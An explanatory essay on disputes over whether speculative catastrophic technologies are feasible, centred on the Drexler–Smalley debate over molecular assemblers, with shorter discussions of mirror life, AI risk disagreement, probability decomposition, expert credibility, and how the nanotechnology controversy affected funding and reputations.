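# Disputes over whether catastrophic technologies are feasible, and their effects on credibility and policy

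## What is disputed when a technology is called infeasible

A speculative catastrophic technology is one that does not yet exist, at least in the form people fear, and that some expect to cause mass harm if it is built. In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would build structures by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The chemist Richard Smalley later replied that basic physical principles rule them out. In 2024 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They judged these organisms to be "at least a decade away", according to Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). The computer scientist Yann LeCun is not very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every mental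 task, because he expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the dangers manageable (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, *Why They Disagree*).

Calling a catastrophic technology infeasible can mean that it breaks physical law, that nobody could engineer it, that it will not come soon, or that it would not do the harm people claim. A listener could come away from any of these claims thinking that the catastrophe is not feasible. A feasibility dispute is a disagreement over any of them, and evidence that settles one may not affect the others.

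### Physics, engineering, timing and harm

A technology is physically possible if it is consistent with the known laws of nature. Engineering attainability is a stricter test, which requires that people could build the technology with tools and resources they could obtain. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007), a philosopher's critique of speculative ethics about nanotechnology, attributes part of the confusion in that field to a failure to separate what does not contradict the laws of nature from what humans can build. The ordinary meaning of "feasible" is closer to engineering attainability. In *Political Feasibility*, the political philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. So a chemist who grants that molecular assemblers break no law of nature can still call them infeasible, and the audience may wrongly conclude that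 the chemist thinks they are physically impossible.

People may also dispute when a device could be built, since one that is possible eventually may still be out of reach for the next ten or fifty years. The last claim, about hazard, is that the technology, once built, would cause the catastrophe described.

In the mid-2000s, the physicist Richard Jones separated physical possibility, difficulty and timing unusually clearly in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. Jones wrote that Drexler's designs do not obviously break physical laws, but would be much harder to build than their proponents think. Surface forces are strong and molecules jostle constantly at that scale, and nobody had a worked-out path from existing tools to the proposed machines. An advocacy group had called a working fabricator "within a decade" plausible, which Jones thought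 highly implausible even if all the underlying science had been under control. Someone could present Jones as a supporter by quoting only the remark about physical laws, or as a flat denier by quoting only the remark about the decade.

Opinion about the danger of mirror life reversed before anyone had built a mirror organism. Early enthusiasts, including the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, thought such an organism would be unable to interact with other life, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026). The same incompatibility later became the reason for alarm, since an immune system that cannot recognise an organism may not be able to stop it. That inference is disputed because some natural bacteria carry mirror-form amino acids in their capsules, and mammals can make antibodies against them. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) therefore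 describes the immune system as "not completely defenseless", though hardly well equipped. The timing is also disputed. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay sympathetic to the warning, estimated that mirror organisms were decades away at the current pace of research, unless AI or something else sped biology up.

Arguments over AI are mostly about timing and harm. Koçak and colleagues used a set of language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but disagree about how fast capability will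 arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and the reasons they give on air may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, the finding suggests that a better description of today's systems is unlikely to end the argument.

### Putting the layers into one number

The probability of catastrophe by a given date breaks down like this:

P(catastrophe by the date) = P(possible) × P(built by then, if possible) × P(catastrophe, if built)

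The engineering and timing questions both depend on the middle factor, since a device nobody can engineer will not exist by any date. An expert has to estimate each factor assuming that the conditions in the earlier ones hold, or the multiplication is wrong. A P(possible) of one half describes the expert's ignorance, because the laws of nature either allow the device or they don't.

A hypothetical expert, Ruth, estimates the three factors at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Her probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in a hundred. Omar accepts her second and third factors but doubts the physics, so he puts the first at 0.05. His probability of catastrophe is 0.001, or one in a thousand.

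On a stage, Ruth and Omar would look like opponents. Suppose, though, that the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and that a precaution costing $10 million would prevent it. The expected loss is $1 billion by Ruth's figures and $100 million by Omar's, so both should want the precaution. They would fall out only over something much more expensive. (How improbable a disaster must be before a given precaution stops being worthwhile is a matter for the later section on decision rules.)

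Experts can also agree on the final probability while disagreeing about every factor. Lena gives 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.01, the same as Ruth's answer, though they disagree on all three factors. A survey of final probabilities alone would show them in agreement. If a laboratory then proved that the device is possible, and everyone's other estimates stayed the same, Ruth's and Omar's answers would both become 0.02, because they had disagreed only about the physics. Lena's would rise to 0.2, ten times Ruth's.

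Multiplying probabilities in this way covers only the specified catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that advanced intelligence does not by itself amount to existential risk and that the claims linking the two need separate investigation. It adds a second term for permanent disaster that occurs without the specified catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control. Refuting one scenario therefore leaves some of the risk unexamined.

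People can skip factors through a habit of speech that Nordmann called the "if and then" syndrome. A sentence opens with a possible development ("if machines could read thoughts") and closes with a consequence that demands attention now ("then we need new privacy law"), and by the end the speaker is treating the possibility as a fact. In Ruth's case, this amounts to setting the first two factors to 1, which turns one in a hundred into one in ten. Nordmann also complained that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect present-day technologies.

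A reasonable answer is that officials cannot wait for solid numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers routinely use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. This seems right, and it does not refute Nordmann's logical point. A rough estimate of the "if" is better than treating it as certain without saying so.

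Sceptics are tempted by the opposite shortcut, which is to write zero for P(possible) and stop. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why an argument for impossibility does not license this. The argument gives the probability of catastrophe on condition that the argument itself is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

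Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. One in a thousand is not a harsh guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get.

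The calculation is weakest in its other guess, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody has a good way to estimate. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, and the report would have been nearly right. The formula does show that "impossible" is a statement about an argument, and that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion is worth having, since both would have to fail.

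### The claim and the person who makes it

Most officials can't check an argument about surface chemistry or immunology, so they ask whether to trust the person making it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) distinguishes deciding what to believe from deciding who to believe. It says a reliable informant must be competent, which means having real information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Both vary with the topic and the audience. Working out how far to trust each person on each topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression instead. They form it quickly. In one experiment the paper describes, participants saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, and their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings that others made with no time limit.

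General impressions are especially harmful in feasibility disputes because the layers call for different kinds of knowledge. A chemist may be able to judge whether a reaction can work but have no special insight into how quickly a rich company could industrialise it, or what the product would do in a forest. Conversely, a campaigner who names an absurdly early date loses credibility, perhaps deservedly, but the mistake is about timing and is little evidence of whether the device is possible.

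In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice might choose between two rival authorities, and distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. The novice has no opinions about the field solid enough to judge the rivals by. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and test each one's eyesight. When the dispute is about a technology that nobody has built, neither authority has seen it work. The novice can still check their credentials and possible conflicts of interest, but they may not yet have a record of correct predictions about that technology.

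*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls it extremely unpromising for novices to study the question themselves, since the experts' training gives them an edge that novices by definition lack. Dan Sperber values argument because a good one can, in principle, persuade someone who distrusts the speaker. But according to PERITIA's summary of his view, *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, speakers can also use reasoning to impress or intimidate an audience that cannot properly assess it. A long technical report may persuade a minister by its reasoning, or it may only impress or intimidate them.

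Outsiders can judge scientists' motives more easily than their chemistry. Several of the scientists who warned against mirror life had earlier regarded making such organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026). Their warnings are probably sincere, because they are arguing against their own research plans, but they could still be wrong about the biology.

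### What governments can do

Governments can respond to a claim of this kind in six broad ways. They can ignore it, commission an assessment, fund work, monitor laboratories and markets for signs that the technology is getting closer, restrict the technology by allowing some activities and attaching conditions to others, or ban it outright. What they fund matters a good deal, because money for the technology itself raises the chance that someone builds it, while money for defences lowers the chance of catastrophe if someone does. RAND's *Oversight of emerging science and technology* counts standards, guidelines, public engagement and international co-operation as policy instruments alongside formal legislation.

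Restrictions and prohibitions can be proposed for the same technology. The Straits Times describes proposals for mirror life that include screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and limiting work aimed at a living mirror organism, while leaving researchers free to make useful mirror molecules. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that the 2024 warning included requests that nobody create mirror bacteria, even as an experiment under the tightest security, and that funders not pay for such work.

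The sensible response depends on why the probability is low as well as how low it is. A government that expects the technology in thirty years has reason to monitor progress and can postpone most of the spending. If its advisers think the technology is physically impossible, there is no progress to monitor, and the money is better spent on a second opinion. If they think it can be built but would be harmless, the money should go toward testing the claim that it is dangerous.

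### Why the disputes last

Experiments often settle ordinary scientific disagreements. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the name trans-scientific to questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. His best-known example is whether a radiation dose of 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly would require about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent. No finite experiment, however large, can prove that something is totally harmless, because a result of no effect shows only that an effect is improbable.

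Rare accidents pose the same difficulty. Engineers in Weinberg's time combined the failure rates of components to calculate that the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident was something like one in ten million per reactor per year. Nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the figure directly would mean running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, which would produce only about one accident at the calculated rate. Weinberg added that engineers can test a full-scale prototype of a jet engine but have to extrapolate for something as large as the Aswan Dam.

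A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutions of science can never answer with questions they cannot answer yet. Whether a molecular machine can carry out a given step is a question of the second kind, since a laboratory may one day answer it. But the experiments need funding. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book that argues for a project to design an assembler, observes that significant doubt about a project's feasibility makes it harder to devote substantial resources to it. Doubt can then sustain itself, because sceptics cite the lack of results, which proponents attribute to the lack of funding.

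For some technologies, the decisive experiment would also create the danger. The direct way to learn whether a mirror bacterium could spread through soil and animals is to make one and release it. Keeping it in a laboratory would answer only some of the questions, and *Microbial Primer* (2026), a short introduction to mirror bacteria, argues that no containment is perfect and that existing methods do not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Researchers have turned to substitutes such as computer models. *Computational Perspectives on Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* (2025) reports a simulation in which mirror-image versions of an antibiotic's targets resisted the drug, and recommends such modelling as a first step because it carries no biological hazard. But simulating one antibiotic and its targets does not show whether the organism could find enough food outdoors,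 and much of the argument about its danger depends on that.

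## Arguments for and against feasibility in the molecular assembler debate

Testing a molecular assembler's chemistry is much safer than testing a mirror bacterium, because a single reaction at the tip of a microscope endangers nobody. But when K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued about assemblers between 2001 and 2003, no laboratory had a programme of such tests, so they argued from theory, from the example of living cells, and from what the other had left out. Both were enthusiastic about nanotechnology, and Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, credited Drexler's first book with starting him in the field.

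People make the same kinds of argument about other technologies that do not exist yet. Most of these arguments support some conclusion, though often not the one the speaker wanted.

### Drexler's proposal

The physicist Richard Feynman said in a 1959 talk that the principles of physics, as far as he could see, did not rule out "maneuvering things atom by atom" (quoted by Dupuy and Grinbaum in Schummer and Baird's *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, 2004). Drexler turned the remark into an engineering proposal. He described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT.

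Chemists usually make molecules by mixing reactants in a liquid, where they collide at random and react wherever their structures allow. Drexler wanted to mount a reactive molecule on a positioning device and push it against a chosen point on the workpiece, so that position would determine which bond formed. He called this mechanosynthesis. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters in which Drexler described to Smalley a factory that would use this method. The smallest devices would make molecular parts, conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, and those would assemble them into products of ordinary size, possibly including another factory.

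Feynman and Drexler both argued from consistency with physical law. If the calculations cover every relevant law, this kind of argument shows that something is physically possible, but not that engineers can build it.

### How fast replicators could spread

*Engines of Creation* describes a hypothetical replicator that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Drexler's figure of "over 68 billion" replicators after ten hours is correct, since 36,000 seconds allows 36 doublings and 2³⁶ is 68,719,476,736. He added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if the chemicals had not run out long before. Those figures are also correct for a replicator of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, the minimal mass given by Freitas (2000) in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*.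 Starting from one such replicator, reaching a tonne takes 69 doublings, or 19 hours, and reaching the mass of the Earth takes about 141, or 39 hours.

In the frightening version, the machines feed on plants and animals instead of the contents of a bottle. They would find carbon and energy wherever they spread, and Drexler warned that they might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this scenario grey goo.

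Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out what would slow self-replicating machines down. Copying would cause little delay. A replicator of about 70 million atoms might copy itself in 100 seconds, and at that rate its descendants could consume the world's biomass in a little over two hours. Travel would take longer. Replicators carried by the wind from a single release site would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could cut this to six hours. A shortage of sulphur, which the published designs used in large amounts, could also slow copying by a factor of up to 41, although a different design might need less.

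Heat turned out to be the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that turning biomass into diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, which the Earth could shed only by warming up and radiating more. His estimate of the time needed for the last doubling is

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

where E is the heat released in joules and T is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins. The number after the minus sign is the solar power, in watts, that the Earth already has to radiate away. Freitas's inputs make E about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the surface warms by 4 degrees, from 281 to 285 kelvins, the denominator is about 10¹⁶ watts and t is 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. Replicators in more of a hurry would heat the planet further and give themselves away sooner.

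Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined at an early stage. This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, and at that efficiency the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the replicators' food. Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency. He also thought that machines able to eat the biosphere would take long, deliberate effort to build and were very unlikely to arise by accident. His analysis therefore suggests that sabotage is a greater concern than accidents, and that the destruction would more likely take months than days. It does not show that the defenders would win, and it does not address whether anyone can build an assembler.

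### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley criticized the idea of molecular assemblers in Scientific American in September 2001. His first argument, which the philosopher Bueno quotes in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, was that assemblers would be useless unless they could copy themselves. An assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything. But if each assembler contained a billion atoms and could copy itself in a second, there would be about a billion billion of them after a minute, and together they could make 50 kilograms a second.

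Drexler and several co-authors replied that *Nanosystems* had proposed a million placements a second, and that a machine working a thousand times faster would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. The correction is fair, but it strengthens Smalley's point about the lone assembler, which would take 19 billion years to make 30 grams at the lower rate. A useful factory needs an enormous number of assemblers working at once, and something has to build them. They could be built without free-roaming replicators, and Drexler later worked on factory designs that used no self-replicating machines.

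Smalley then argued that the assembler could not work at all, for two reasons. He thought that controlling a reaction meant controlling every atom near the reaction site, with a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators' fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that stuck to a finger well enough to be carried might not let go in the right place. Smalley wrote in the article that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", a phrase quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

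Drexler answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. In his designs, one tool holds a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms need no separate handling because they are already bonded to their neighbours. If that is right, Smalley had criticized a design that Drexler never proposed. His criticism could still apply if the real design had the same fatal flaw. Smalley argued that it did, because a molecule contains more atoms than a single atom does and so would need even more fingers. This argument fails because chemists routinely get the product they want from reactions in a flask, without fingers to control the atoms.

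The stickiness objection was more successful, because Drexler's side accepted that it applied to some reactions. They denied that it applied to all of them, so chemists would have to check each reaction separately. Drexler ended his open letter by quoting Smalley's remark that scientists who say something is possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who say it is impossible are probably wrong.

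### Enzymes, water and chemistry without a solvent

Drexler's side also pointed to living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in a specified order without any trouble from fat or sticky fingers. This is an existence proof, an argument that something can be built because something like it already exists. Such an argument is sound when the existing thing has the property in dispute. The ribosome therefore refutes the claim that no molecular machine can assemble molecules precisely, but it proves much less about Drexler's factories, which were supposed to be dry and stiff and to make diamond.

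Smalley agreed that a device using something like enzymes and ribosomes could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the enzymes would come from, how the device would detect when one needed replacing, and what it could make. He wrote that enzymes work only in water and that living things have never made silicon crystals, steel or aluminium. Bueno calls this Smalley's dilemma. An assembler that uses water cannot make most of the materials of modern technology, and one that works without water needs chemistry that nobody knows.

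Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water to work. Many work in non-aqueous environments, as the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov had been showing since 1984, and Drexler said so in a response reported in The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*. But these enzymes still do not make steel, so correcting this premise of Smalley's does not reduce what Drexler has to prove.

Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use "machine-phase" chemistry, in which conveyors and positioning devices bring the reactants together, as solvents and random thermal motion do in a flask. He argued that chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could imitate some of the effects of a solvent or catalyst, and that keeping other molecules at a distance would prevent most side reactions. He expected well-chosen reactants to allow millions of steps a second, as reliable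 as the switching in a computer.

Smalley thought that Drexler had changed the subject from chemistry back to mechanics. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and the arm controls only a few of those dimensions. Something like an enzyme, working in a liquid, would have to guide the atoms. Smalley suspected that the reactions an arm could perform reliably would make "a very, very short list".

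Both sides cited biology. Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, observed that Drexler and his opponents all described living systems as machines but held very different views of them. Richard Jones, for instance, took cells as evidence that advanced molecular machinery would probably follow nature's soft, wet designs rather than look like shrunken gears. Cells could therefore show that molecular machinery was possible while supporting a different design from Drexler's.

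### Whether heat would spoil the aim

Molecules jostle constantly, as Jones had also pointed out, so a positioned tip never stays quite still. The size of the error is easy to estimate. Think of the tip as sitting on a spring of stiffness k_s. At temperature T, heat gives the spring an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The energy of a spring with a typical displacement σ is ½k_sσ², and setting the two equal gives

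σ² = kT / k_s

At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ² is 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres, so σ is about 0.02 nanometres, compared with about 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring atoms in diamond. A tip this stiff would be off target by 0.1 nanometres or more in a given direction only about one millionth of the time.

The result is sensitive to stiffness. At 1 newton per metre, σ rises to 0.064 nanometres, and the tip would be off by at least 0.1 nanometres about 12 per cent of the time. Cooling the stiffer tip to 4 kelvins would reduce its movement to about 0.002 nanometres.

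So heat alone does not prevent a machine from aiming at the right atom, even at room temperature, provided that everything between the tip and the workpiece is stiff enough. But the formula does not account for chemistry. A perfectly aimed tool might still tear a hydrogen atom off the surface, break at the wrong bond or fail to release its cargo. Smalley was talking about these unwanted reactions, and only calculations or experiments on particular molecules can show how common they are.

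### The missing strategy

In his last letter, Smalley took Drexler's "failure to provide a working strategy" as implicit agreement that the idea could not work.

If nobody can describe the steps from present tools to a molecular assembler, that is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build one soon. The physicist Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, made this objection much better than Smalley did. He called computer-controlled chemistry on single atoms and molecules a "demonstrably valid concept", but said that *Nanosystems* did not give the detailed reactions an assembler would have to carry out for each material. Nobody had yet performed even the most basic reaction, mechanically pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface. Moriarty expected that any working set of reactions would cover only a few materials, and he thought the claim that assemblers could make virtually anything was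 fundamentally flawed.

To conclude that assemblers are impossible because no one has found a way to build them shifts the burden of proof, since it treats the proponents' lack of evidence as evidence against them. The lack of a pathway can be evidence of impossibility, depending on how hard people have looked for one. Suppose an observer initially gives assemblers a 50 per cent chance of being possible. If someone would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding a working strategy by 2003 were assemblers possible, the lack of one should lower the observer's estimate to about 9 per cent. If that chance was only 10 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 47 per cent. According to Moriarty, no experimental programme on mechanosynthesis existed even in 2005, so the second case is probably closer to what happened.

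Drexler, by contrast, suggested that Smalley's reliance on imaginary fingers might lead people to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism, and he said that his analysis had survived a decade of scientific scrutiny. How much that survival supports his analysis depends on whether many able chemists had tried to refute it or most had ignored it. It is fair to ask proponents for a pathway before paying for a factory, and to ask critics for a calculation before accepting that the factory is impossible.

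Both men also appealed to consequences. Drexler wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be like unilateral disarmament. Smalley, who worried about public support for nanotechnology, had recently read 30 essays by Houston-area students and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Consequences are a good reason to investigate a claim and present it carefully, but a machine's danger or military value is not evidence of whether it can be built.

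### Whether the two talked past each other

Bueno thought the dispute between Drexler and Smalley was largely a case of incommensurability, a term philosophers of science use when rival views share no standard for judging between them. Drexler approached assemblers as an engineer and asked whether a design violated any known principle. He called this work "theoretical applied science" and counted a sound calculation as a result, so by his standard *Nanosystems* had already succeeded. Smalley, as a chemist, wanted effects that someone could produce and control in a laboratory, and by that standard the work had hardly begun. The two also relied on different theories and had different pictures of what an assembler was.

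Bueno found common ground between Drexler and Smalley, who both accepted that work at this scale requires instruments such as the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms. He argued from this that Smalley's overall approach was more adequate because Smalley demanded detectable results, but added that this did not show Smalley's criticisms of the assembler to be correct.

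The argument from instruments is doubtful, because people might need a microscope to build a device but not to work out whether it would break a law of physics. Bueno also wrote that Drexler had answered neither half of the water dilemma. That seems a little harsh, since Drexler did say what would replace the solvent, though only in a sentence.

Drexler and Smalley also disagreed about at least one empirical question, which was whether pushing well-chosen molecules together, with no liquid around them, would usually give the intended product. Drexler expected that it would, and Smalley expected that it would not. People can test this without sharing a philosophy of science, and Bueno was right that the answer would come from instruments.

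### What experiments had shown by 2026

The best evidence comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how its researchers reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary instrument moves a sharp needle over a flat surface. In the inverted version, a broad, flat silicon chip moves above tall molecules standing on a surface. Each molecule serves as the needle that images the chip and as a tool that can add atoms to it or remove them.

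The researchers first used the molecules to pull hydrogen atoms off the chip, which nobody had managed in 2005. Thanabalasingam, Barrera and colleagues (2026) told a conference in June 2026 that they could do this reproducibly. The hydrogen atom faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, nearly 50 times kT at room temperature, when the chip and the molecule are some distance apart. The team calculated that the barrier disappears once the two are close enough, according to Somewhereville (2026), a website that reproduced part of the paper. Pushing the molecules together therefore does seem to be enough for this reaction, although the surface was silicon and *Nanosystems* had concentrated on diamond.

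Adding atoms is harder, because the tool has to let go of them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. They worked in these steps at 4 kelvins:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave a reactive site.
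2. They knocked the iodine off the tool with a voltage, away from the site.
3. They set the voltage to zero and brought the chip towards the tool, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
4. They pulled the chip away, which broke the bond between the carbon and the tool and left the carbon pair on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team arranged nine carbon pairs in an X. They also placed one pair on top of another to make a four-carbon chain, then built two such chains side by side. Across all steps, 327 of 351 attempts gave the intended result. Nine of the failures pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead, and one probably pulled out a silicon atom.

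The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54 per cent, and that it often tore out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool for tearing out silicon, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs. It succeeded in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvins. (A run of 163 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2 per cent.)

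These results favour Drexler on his most direct disagreement with Smalley. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without enzymes or liquid, and most went as planned. When one went badly, changing the surface or tool improved it, much as Drexler had said it would. Smalley's short list has also held up so far, since the three papers cover only the removal of hydrogen, the removal of silicon and the addition of carbon pairs. Outsiders have reason to be somewhat cautious about the numbers, because all the authors have ties to the company, which keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property. The authors include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had spent more than two decades on the theory, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

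Nobody has built a molecular assembler. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called the carbon work a step closer to one, but the remaining distance is very large. In the carbon experiments, each tool delivered its cargo once, and the researchers then moved to a fresh one. Chemists had made all the tools by ordinary synthesis, and the microscope that did the positioning cannot build another microscope.

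Errors also accumulate with each step. The four steps that produced the pair of carbon chains succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, so the whole sequence would work on the first try about 70 per cent of the time. Freitas's minimal replicator has 70 million atoms. An error rate of about one in a hundred million per atom would be needed to place them one after another with an even chance of making no mistake. Error correction would relax that requirement, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that one of their operations had left behind, but their longest sequences removed only about ten atoms.

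Automation has begun to help with the labour of positioning molecules. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. According to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, the system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper in about 900 moves over more than 25 hours. A person still had to repair the microscope's tip occasionally. The task was easier than an assembler's would be, because the system slid molecules across a surface without bonding them into a solid.

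In December 2003, the inventor Kurzweil predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. The Oak Ridge system took about a minute per move. At that speed, 70 million moves would take 133 years.

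## How the nanotechnology dispute affected reputations, funding and law

While Drexler and Smalley argued about molecular assemblers, governments were deciding how much to spend on nanotechnology. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-agency US research programme. Its budget request grew from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004, according to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), a report on a bill to write the programme into law. The committee expected the money to produce better computer chips, disk drives and cancer treatments. Researchers in those fields wanted the public to be excited about nanotechnology, and some, including Smalley, worried that the idea of Drexler's machines would make people afraid of it.

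### Grey goo reaches the public

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. Joy feared technologies that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or an assembler might multiply, and a small group might make one without the rare materials a nuclear weapon requires. Joy used grey goo as an example and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research.

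Joy had read Drexler years earlier without being especially alarmed. According to the essay, this changed in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. This advance was a good reason to expect faster computers, but much weaker evidence that anyone could build a machine that eats plants and copies itself.

In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a swarm of tiny self-reproducing machines escapes from a plant in the Nevada desert and hunts people. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, although he wrote the next year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the scenario. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group, had meanwhile asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its main concern, unrelated to assemblers, was that companies were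 selling very small particles before anyone had checked whether they were poisonous.

Researchers could still lose their funding because of a false alarm. Genetically modified food had recently met fierce public opposition in Europe, and Sparrow (2007) observed in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* that writers on nanotechnology often cited it as a warning. The House committee also mentioned the public debates about biotechnology. It quoted a 2002 National Academy of Sciences review, which found that speculation about nanotechnology, much of it "wildly uninformed", had already frightened some of the public.

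### Who could speak for nanotechnology

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to separate science from non-science. Those who draw this line influence who can speak for a field and often who receives its grants. Boundary work can be justified, since some people who claim to be scientists are cranks. But those who do it may also benefit from where they draw the line, and an argument about who counts as a scientist can easily replace an argument about chemistry.

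Drexler had once been an insider. In 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee whose chairman, Al Gore, was a fan of his ideas, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*. But *The incredible shrinking man*, a Wired profile by Regis (2004), called Drexler the godfather of nanotechnology and an industry outcast whom "big science" had shoved aside.

Mark Modzelewski headed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a lobbying group for companies that sold or hoped to sell nanotechnology. He dismissed molecular manufacturing as "futuristic sci-fi notions", in remarks to US News that appear in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, and said the legitimate scientific community had no interest in it. (MNT stands for molecular nanotechnology, another name for Drexler's proposal.) Semiconductor Digest's *Nano’s path to the White House paved with experts and acronyms* reported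 that Modzelewski also sat on a technical group that advised the president's council on science.

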